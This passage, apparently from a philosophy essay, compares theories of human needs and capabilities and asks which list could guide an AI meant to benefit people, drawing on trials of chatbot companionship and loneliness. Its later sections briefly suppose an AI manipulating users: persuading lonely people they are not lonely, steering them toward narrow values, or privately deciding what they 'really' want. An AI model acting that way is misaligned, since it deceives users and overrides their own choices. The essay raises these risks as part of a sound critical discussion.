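| **None** | | Health care; a safe environment |

Nussbaum's list of capabilities overlaps a great deal with Doyal and Gough's list of needs, although the two projects began independently. Nussbaum gives special importance to bodily integrity, and to practical reason and affiliation because they shape how people pursue everything else. Gough points out that these three are close to health, autonomy and participation, the central ideas of his own theory.

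Nussbaum's practical reason only partly matches Doyal and Gough's critical autonomy, because practical reason doesn't require political freedom. A nun in a dictatorship can have practical reason if the government doesn't interfere with her freedom of conscience.

Gough counts health care and a safe environment as gaps in Nussbaum's list of capabilities. These gaps are smaller than they seem, because the list includes a real opportunity to be healthy. People don't have that opportunity in a town with poisoned air and no doctors, so a government that took the list seriously would have to provide health care and a safe environment.

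The disagreement about nature is more serious. Gough finds it "incredible" that living in relation to animals and plants should rank with bodily integrity, and Nussbaum acknowledges that there is no consensus on it yet.

Because Nussbaum lists opportunities, she can also include things that many people would never choose, such as sexual satisfaction. Sexual relationships failed Doyal and Gough's test for a universal need. A contented monk shows that not everyone needs to have sex, but his example doesn't show that people can do without the freedom to have it.

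### Sen's objections to needs

Sen thought the basic needs approach was an important advance, but he wanted to absorb it into his capability approach. In *Does a Basic Needs Approach Require Capabilities?*, Reader (2006) argues that defenders of the basic needs approach can answer all the capability theorists' criticisms, and that the capability approach displaced it too hastily. According to Robeyns, Reader thinks many of the criticisms depend on implausibly narrow interpretations of what a need is.

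Sen mainly objected that people typically define basic needs as needs for commodities. The need for food then becomes a need for a fixed amount of food, and a ration that suits Milo leaves the wrestler with parasites hungry. A needs theorist can reply that food is only a satisfier, a means of meeting the need to be well nourished. Both wrestlers have that need, but the one with parasites requires more food to meet it. The same reply applies to the linen shirt, which is one way of meeting a need for other people's respect.

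Sen's complaint is a fairer description of what many programs did than of the theory behind them. Crocker reports that in 1984 Streeten himself asked whether basic needs were the conditions for a full, long and healthy life or a particular bundle of goods. Fardell (2020) argues in *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs* that the leading theorists meant the full life, but that in practice the approach focused on delivering material goods.

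Sen also worried that concentrating on minimum requirements would weaken opposition to inequality. If a government's duty ends when everyone has enough to eat, the rich can feel justified in keeping the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that meeting everyone's needs may require redistribution from rich to poor. What people need for a decent life can also rise with the general standard of living in their society. Doyal and Gough go beyond a minimum by asking for the best achievable health and autonomy.

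These replies don't fully answer Sen, because Gough accepts that his principle of bringing everyone up to a threshold leaves open what to do about inequality above it. But Sen uses thresholds too, since he defines a *basic* capability as the ability to achieve certain crucially important functionings up to certain levels. Crocker once thought Sen rejected thresholds altogether, but later withdrew the claim.

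Sen called need a more passive concept than capability because talk of needs leads people to ask what others can do for a person rather than what the person can do. In 2009 he added that seeing people only in terms of their needs gives "a rather meagre view of humanity".

Gough answers that autonomy is one of his two basic needs, so nobody can meet a person's needs while treating that person as passive. Fardell adds that people need to do things as well as have them, and that others generally can't do these things for them. A neighbor can bring someone dinner, for example, but can't make friends for them.

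According to Fardell, the development economist Sabina Alkire objects to some versions of the basic needs approach because they list autonomy as one need among several, when people should have freedom in how they pursue every need on the list. A hospital, for example, could give its patients excellent food and a vote on its board but still not let them decide what to eat. Gough concedes that he and Doyal underplayed the distinction between functionings and capabilities.

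### Objections to capabilities

When people are in need, others have a strong reason to help them, but people can lack a capability, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia's example of the option to buy a fancy sports car, without anyone needing to do anything about it. The concept of capability doesn't limit which opportunities count, so somebody has to separate the important from the trivial. Sen's concept of basic capabilities does this in principle, but working out which functionings are crucial, and at what level, is much the same as drawing up a list of needs.

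Gough complains that Sen's own examples, which include being happy, being well fed, having self-respect and being able to choose, are a strange mixture of feelings, physical conditions and specifically liberal values. Robeyns defends Sen by distinguishing the capability approach from particular theories that use it. Robeyns argues that the general approach should not have a single list, because a list for measuring poverty should differ from one for a theory of justice. This is a good reason for Sen not to choose a list, but anyone who applies the approach still has to choose one. *Critiquing capabilities* (2009) makes the more political complaint that the concept distracts people from the struggle to name and claim their needs.

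Capabilities are also hard to observe. If a person might or might not achieve each of ten functionings, there are up to 1,024 possible combinations (2¹⁰), and a researcher sees only the one that the person ends up with. This is why Rawls thought the approach demanded too much information. Researchers can use what people achieve to estimate what they could have achieved, for example by using people's health to estimate their opportunity to be healthy. But doing this with body weight would put the fasting woman and the famine victim in the same category, and capabilities were introduced to tell them apart.

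Choice also matters less for people who cannot choose. A newborn gets nothing from an opportunity to drink milk unless somebody feeds her, and a patient in a coma can't take up an offer of treatment. Nussbaum allows for this with children, whom a government may have to compel to go to school. Sen conceded that the language of needs suits children, the ill and the severely disabled. Everyone has been a child and most people will be seriously ill at some point, so this is a large concession. *Human Rights and the Minimally Good Life* similarly argues that theories on which human rights protect autonomy cannot explain why people without autonomy have a right to meet their needs. Doyal and Gough's theory has similar trouble with anyone who can't take part in social life, such as a coma patient who will never wake up.

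Even for adults, an extra option isn't always worth having. If engineers bring clean water to a village, they have no reason to keep the polluted well open just to give the villagers a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions that capability theorists have been accused of "freedom fetishism". The accusation is somewhat unfair, since these theorists usually consider what people achieve as well as what they could achieve.

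### Human dignity and the conditions for taking part

Nussbaum first derived her list using a method from Aristotle, looking for areas of life in which nearly everyone has to make choices. By 2000 she was asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She hopes that people with different religions and philosophies can accept her answer as a basis for politics without sharing deeper beliefs. Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Nussbaum revised the list after discussions with academics from different cultures and with women's groups, notably in India.

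Gough doubts that Nussbaum has shown such a consensus. Conversations in a few places are no substitute for asking people across some 200 countries, and he thinks she never systematically compared her list with the values of the poor. If she made that comparison, people might keep adding to the list, while those who had adapted to deprivation might ask for too little.

Nussbaum replies that people's judgments are more reliable when others respect them as equals and they can learn about the world without fear or desperate want. She also claims that people who gain a capability rarely want to lose it. Some women go back to wearing the veil, for example, but they seldom insist that all women must wear it.

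It is sensible to give people's agreement more weight once they have education, equal respect and freedom from fear. But these are already on Nussbaum's list of capabilities, so their agreement can't provide fully independent evidence that everyone should have them.

Doyal and Gough instead identify health and autonomy as basic needs because anyone must have them to take part in social life, and they rely on research to find out what produces them. People can check whether clean water prevents disease without sharing a view of human dignity. The disadvantage is that this argument supports fewer claims. If a healthy, competent factory worker never has time to play, Nussbaum can object directly, while Doyal and Gough can object only if the lack of play damages the worker's health or autonomy.

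Gough argues that the capability approach depends on a theory of need. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Nussbaum defended a lasting list of capabilities on the grounds that human need is "a relatively stable matter". This suggests that she uses needs to decide which capabilities are important. It does not show that a government should aim at health, for example, rather than at the opportunity to be healthy.

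### A man who refuses an operation

Suppose the man with the blocked artery learns about it, and a surgeon offers him a free operation. He turns it down because he doesn't want anyone to cut him open. He understands that he may die, he isn't depressed, and nobody is pressuring him.

Nussbaum holds that for adults the proper political goal is capability, not functioning. On this view, if a sick man has a real opportunity to be treated, the government has given him what it owes him in this respect, even if he is still ill.

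On Doyal and Gough's view, a man who refuses treatment for his artery still needs it, because refusing does not improve his condition. But he also needs autonomy, and meeting one need does not make up for failing to meet the other. Operating on him against his will would protect his health but undermine his autonomy, and Doyal and Gough give no formula for weighing the two. Their emphasis on informed choice suggests that they would let him refuse. Gough admits that the idea of capability would help in answering the charge of paternalism.

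Neither view, then, supports operating on the man against his will, but they can still support different actions afterwards. Suppose a nurse has one free afternoon. She could visit the man and talk him through the operation again, which may well change his mind. Or she could drive a second patient to the hospital. This patient has a milder form of the same condition and wants the operation, but has no other way to get there.

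If the nurse wants to give people capabilities, she should drive the second patient, who has no real opportunity to have the operation, rather than visit the man, who already has that opportunity. If she wants to reduce unmet need, both patients count, and she has a strong reason to visit the man because his condition is more dangerous.

Most people would probably choose the second patient, who has asked for help and can't get it. Visiting the other patient could still be worthwhile, because he may have misunderstood a risk or be worried about losing his job. In either case, his opportunity was less real than it looked, and Nussbaum would have a reason to send the nurse to him too. Sen is interested in functionings as well as capabilities, so he might also say that the illness itself makes the man's life go worse.

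A health ministry faces the same choice when it measures its success. If it offers the operation to 100 people and 10 make an informed decision to refuse, it has given all 100 the capability but met the need for treatment of only 90.

The two views agree again if severe depression explains the man's refusal. Doyal and Gough would say he lacks autonomy of agency, and Nussbaum would say he lacks practical reason, so both could give his refusal less weight. They would also agree if the patient were his six-year-old daughter, since a child's refusal doesn't settle whether doctors should treat her.

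### Combining the two

In *Valuing Freedoms* (2002), Alkire tried to combine the needs and capability approaches. She defined a basic capability as "a capability to meet a basic need", so a theory of need determines what matters and people remain free to decide whether to pursue it. On this definition, being able to buy a sports car isn't a basic capability, but being able to eat well is. A woman who fasts by choice still has that capability, while a famine victim doesn't.

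According to Robeyns, Alkire rejected Sen's claims that the basic needs approach concentrates too much on commodities and treats people as passive. She accepted that it confines attention to the most desperate situations, but thought this could be a strength. She also accepted that it lacked solid philosophical foundations. Robeyns is less sure about that, because philosophers such as Wiggins, as well as Doyal and Gough, had developed sophisticated theories of need. She thinks the problem was that development economists and philosophers of need seldom worked together, whereas Sen did both kinds of work himself.

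Fardell builds on Alkire's definition, arguing that if people must have certain capabilities to avoid poverty, then they *need* those capabilities, so it is a mistake to treat needs and capabilities as rival concepts. Only some needs are capabilities, and some capabilities, such as opportunities for more and more pleasure, may be good to have without being needs.

Fardell also argues that needs don't have to be minimal or merely means to something else. A thing can be necessary because it is part of a good life, as a roof is part of a house. If no life can be good without friendship, people need friendship even if it leads to nothing else. This answers Sen's suggestion that needs are only instrumental, but anyone who uses this definition first has to say what a good life contains, which Doyal and Gough tried to avoid.

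Fardell's account works better than Alkire's for people who cannot choose. The man with the artery problem may need only the opportunity to have an operation, but a newborn needs the milk itself.

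## Which list of needs could guide an AI meant to benefit people

An AI system meant to benefit people has to work from some idea of what is good for them. Developers now rely heavily on what people ask for, what they click on and how they rate a system's answers. These reveal preferences, and people can prefer things that do them little good.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured how such preferences change over time. The researchers adjusted a language model to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. Then 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the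 twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Developers often train models on ratings of short conversations, so they may be making the models warmer than users will want a month later.

Collecting ratings over a longer period would help, but a list of needs would give designers something besides ratings to check, such as whether daily users are still sleeping, seeing their friends and making their own decisions.

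### What researchers and developers have proposed

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Positive Alignment* that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. The team includes researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They take flourishing to include health, meaning, good character and close relationships, but they decline to choose a single theory of the good life. They want users and communities to decide what a system should aim at. One person might want it only to follow instructions, while another might ask it to hold them to their long-term goals. This respects people who make a choice, but many users never change a setting, so the developer still has to choose a default.

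Laukkonen and colleagues also point out that most benchmarks test for failures. HarmBench, for example, covers 510 harmful behaviors. A flourishing benchmark could instead grade a model's advice about health or friendship, but good advice doesn't guarantee that anyone's life improves. Such a benchmark would also miss slow effects like the one Kirk and colleagues found, unless it followed users for weeks.

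*ValuePilot* (Luo, Lam and colleagues, 2025) describes a decision-making system built on six values: curiosity, energy, security, happiness, intimacy and fairness. The choice of values drew partly on Maslow but did not use his levels or his order. The system estimates how far each possible action serves each value, then weights the values by how important the user says they are. In a test with 40 people, it matched their rankings of actions more closely than several large language models did.

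That makes ValuePilot good at predicting choices, but not necessarily at protecting needs, which are supposed to matter even for people who don't value them. If a user rates a value's importance at *p*, from 0 to 1, the system converts the rating to a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−10(*p* − 0.5))), which exaggerates high and low ratings. If someone rates security at 0.2, its weight is about 0.05, so it barely affects what the system recommends.

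The levels in Ogot's *A Maslow-Inspired Hierarchy of Engagement with AI Model* (2025) describe how people and organizations adopt AI and do not rank users' needs.

In October 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values because instructions don't cover every situation. The revision has five core values, including care and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant norms and doing reliable work. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to Doyal and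 Gough's autonomy of agency. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully behave this way.

OpenAI is wary of letting models act on a list of needs, and its Model Spec is not such a list. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead help people reflect, for example before they send an angry email. OpenAI wrote earlier that its goal is to benefit humanity, but that it does not want models to pursue this goal on their own. If a model that followed the Spec knew about the man's blocked artery, it would tell him and leave the decision to him.

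Mowshowitz regrets that OpenAI removed an instruction to love humanity, and contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue.

### Five tests

A list that could guide such a system should do well on five tests:

1. People from different cultures could accept the reasons for it.
2. It covers most of what matters in a person's life.
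3. Somebody can measure whether people's needs are met.
4. It helps when meeting one need gets in the way of another.
5. It gives people some protection against others running their lives for their own good.

The table applies these tests to the three lists of needs, with Nussbaum's capabilities for comparison:

| Test | Maslow | Max-Neef | Doyal and Gough | Nussbaum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification across cultures | Weak. He relied heavily on his own judgment of who was healthy. | Partial. Communities choose the satisfiers, but he never derived the nine needs. | Strong for health and autonomy of agency, weaker for critical autonomy. | Partial. She hopes for a consensus on human dignity that nobody has yet demonstrated. |
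| Coverage | Fairly good. It runs from food to personal growth. | Strong. It includes idleness, creation and identity. | Limited. Play and beauty count only if they support health or autonomy. | Strong. It includes play and contact with nature. |
| Measurability | Partial. Surveys can cover most of the needs, but self-actualization is vague. | Weak. He set no level that counts as enough. | Strongest, especially for physical health. | Weak. Researchers can see what people do more easily than what they could have done. |
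| Guidance in conflicts | Clear but unreliable. The evidence for his order is weak, and it concerns motives. | Partial. He looks for satisfiers that serve several needs, but has no rule if there are none. | Partial. Health and autonomy come first, with no formula for weighing one against the other. | Partial. She wants every capability secured up to a threshold, which may be impossible. |
| Protection against paternalism | Weak. He thought needs were mostly unconscious, which invites others to interpret them. | Strong in a workshop, where people fill in the matrix themselves. | Fairly good. Autonomy is itself a basic need. | Strongest. Adults may turn down any opportunity. |

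Doyal and Gough's list is the best starting point for an AI used all over the world. Its justification depends least on a particular idea of the good life, and researchers can check many of its claims about what keeps people healthy. The list leaves out much of what matters to people, which would be a serious fault if the AI tried to promote everything on it and nothing else, but matters much less if the AI uses it only to notice serious harm.

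Measuring needs is harder for a chatbot than the table suggests. Doyal and Gough designed their indicators for comparing countries, and a chatbot can't use a national rate of severe depression to determine whether the person typing is depressed. A developer could survey a sample of users to estimate how users are doing on average, but in a single conversation the chatbot has only what the user chooses to tell it.

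An AI that strictly applied Maslow's order of needs would respond badly to a student who mentions that she skipped lunch and asks for help with a poem. It would address her hunger first, even though she wants help with the poem and can eat afterwards. The order is still tempting because Maslow's is the only one of the four lists with a simple ranking.

### A lonely user

Suppose Lena has moved to a city where she knows nobody. She talks to a chatbot for two hours every night and says it is the best part of her day. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 33 percent of people had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily.

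Lena has enough food and a safe room, so Maslow would expect her to be preoccupied with love. He thought people need to give affection as well as receive it, and a chatbot doesn't need anything from her. Doyal and Gough include close relationships on their list, and would worry if her isolation were damaging her health or her ability to act. Nussbaum would ask whether Lena has a real opportunity to make friends. If she does and prefers the chatbot, that is her choice, but if she is too anxious to speak to anyone, she may not have much choice.

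Max-Neef's theory of satisfiers is the most useful here, because it draws attention to how the chatbot affects both her need for affection and her other needs. If the chatbot gave her a false sense of company, it would be a pseudo-satisfier. Several recent trials are relevant to this question.

*A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three activities for two weeks. Some texted a fellow new student every day, some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the rest wrote a short journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students with a human partner and about 2 percent in the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

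*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that Sam's messages were more empathetic than the human partners' messages. But the students showed much less empathy toward Sam than toward a human partner, and perhaps people need to support someone else to feel close to them. A third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details at the end. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory, which may have given them an advantage, and few of the students were very lonely to begin with.

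Other trials also found little benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to psychological and social health after four weeks. Over that time, people became sadder about conversations ending, even though they felt less understood.

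These results fit only part of Max-Neef's definition of a pseudo-satisfier. Students felt better just after texting Sam, so the chatbot may have given them a false sense of company for an hour or so. But that feeling didn't last, and by the end of two weeks they could tell that they were still lonely.

A pseudo-satisfier may also eventually prevent people from meeting the need, but the evidence is mixed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who used it longer ended up lonelier and socialized less, even after accounting for how lonely they were and how much they socialized at the start. But participants chose how long to use it, so people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. 404 Media describes a year-long survey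 of more than 2,000 people in which chatbot use predicted later loneliness and loneliness predicted later chatbot use, though both effects were small.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, ran the most informative experiment on whether AI crowds out human company. They paid 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for a single day, and used a browser extension to block access. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group:

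- became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile of loneliness;
- saw more people in person;
- reported no significant difference in mood;
- were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended, by 0.16 standard deviations.

At that last survey, the two-week group also reported more competence and autonomy, two of the three needs in self-determination theory, although the groups had not differed on either when the ban ended.

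Hardly any of these people used AI mainly for company. Only 3.2 percent of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the ban, some participants asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues instead. A user who gets a recipe from the assistant doesn't call her mother for it, so the assistant looks more like an inhibiting satisfier, which meets one need while making others harder to meet.

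The effect was small, and participants knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for longer may have expected to socialize more. Dropout was also uneven, with 86 percent of the two-week group completing the main study's final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for the difference in dropout.

For Lena, the trials suggest that the chatbot won't do much about her loneliness and that regular contact with another newcomer might. They don't show that taking the chatbot away now would leave her better off. Someone who is housebound, or awake and frightened at three in the morning, may have nobody else to talk to. The trials of chatbots as company mostly used models from 2024, and newer ones could be better company or harder to give up.

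Zhao and colleagues recommend designing assistants that actively support social interaction. Lena's chatbot could keep talking to her while asking about the people in her classes and helping her write to one of them. It should not claim to miss her when she logs off.

### A risky fast

A second user asks for a plan for a five-day water fast to keep a religious vow. He mentions that he takes insulin for diabetes. Taking insulin without food can lower his blood sugar dangerously, and stopping insulin can be dangerous too.

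Maslow's hierarchy describes what motivates people, so it gives the AI no reason to overrule this man. In Max-Neef's terms, the fast may serve his needs for identity and participation while threatening his subsistence. The AI could help him look for a way to meet all three needs. Many religious traditions excuse sick people from fasting, and his own may offer another way to keep the vow. If he rejects every alternative, Max-Neef's matrix doesn't determine what the AI should do next.

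Doyal and Gough's two basic needs, physical health and autonomy of agency, conflict here as they did in the case of the refused operation. Telling the fasting man exactly why his fast is dangerous serves both needs, because autonomy of agency requires understanding. Nussbaum would give his decision great weight, but if he fell into a coma, he would lose the opportunity to eat and most other opportunities.

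The lists therefore support much the same first response: explain the danger, urge him to see his doctor before he starts, and help him work out what to ask. They are less helpful if he understands all this and still wants the plan. The AI could then refuse to write it, and especially to suggest insulin doses. Refusing leaves him free to fast, whereas exaggerating the risks to frighten him would not respect his choice. But he might go ahead with less information than he needs, so the AI should still describe the warning signs of low blood sugar and tell him when to break the fast and call for help. A doctor could go further because she can test his blood and adjust his treatment.

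The answer would be different if he were fourteen or had written earlier that he wanted to punish himself by not eating, because Doyal and Gough, like Nussbaum, would then give his choice less weight. A chatbot may have to judge this from a few messages and will sometimes be wrong.

### The case against any list

The company that writes a list of needs for a popular AI system decides what counts as good for millions of people who had no say in it. It may also have money at stake, and a company that sells AI companions, for instance, will be tempted to count a chatbot as a close relationship. Laukkonen and colleagues warn that a system built to promote flourishing can push users toward a narrow set of values without telling them.

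Mistakes also affect more people than they would in a clinic. Laukkonen and colleagues report that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems every month. If a list of needs led these systems to misjudge one user in a thousand, that would be more than a million people. A patient can get a second opinion because doctors don't all make the same mistakes, but asking the same model again will often produce the same error.

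Another danger is that developers will optimize an indicator instead of the need it is meant to measure. Sam would have looked like a success if they had measured only students' mood right after texting, but after two weeks it had done no better than a journal at reducing loneliness. Loneliness scores could also mislead developers, because a chatbot trained to lower them might learn to persuade people that they aren't lonely, or that friends are more trouble than they're worth.

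### Using needs as a floor

An AI trained without a list of needs still isn't neutral. If developers train it on ratings, they are in effect treating approval as the good to aim for, and they still choose who the raters are and what they see. So the objections about power and scale also apply to training on preferences. This weakens the claim that ratings are safer, but it doesn't show that a list of needs is safe.

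A better reply is to have the AI use the list only when somebody risks serious harm. It would then warn them, ask questions, suggest alternatives or, in extreme cases, decline to help. Otherwise, people would decide for themselves. A man who wants to spend his savings on a vintage motorcycle would get help choosing one, as long as he could still pay his rent. Doyal and Gough's short list suits this purpose because it leaves play, beauty and religion to each person instead of ranking them. Mistakes would also do less damage, since the list would not affect most conversations and a false alarm would often mean only an unnecessary warning.

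Developers could reduce the problem with indicators by using them to audit a model rather than to train it. They might regularly pay a random sample of users to take a break from it, as Zhao and colleagues did, and compare their sleep, friendships and loneliness with those of other users. The model would have little chance to learn to manipulate the results, but developers who used them to choose between new versions would still favor whatever scored well.

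Sharing control over the list is harder. Laukkonen and colleagues want many centers of oversight, with room for communities to adapt systems to their own values. But a community can disagree with one of its members. Suppose a young woman wants to leave a strict religious group whose elders set up the AI that everyone there uses. To protect her, the floor would have to guarantee her access to information about life outside the group, and help with leaving if she asked for it. Both belong to critical autonomy, the part of Doyal and Gough's theory that the elders are least likely to accept.

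A floor also works better for sudden dangers than for slow ones. The man with diabetes could be in danger within a day, but no single evening with a chatbot does Lena serious harm. The AI would have to track her social life for months to notice a problem, and many people would find that intrusive even if it was for their own good. Developers could ask users in advance whether they want this tracking, show them what the AI has recorded, and let them turn it off.
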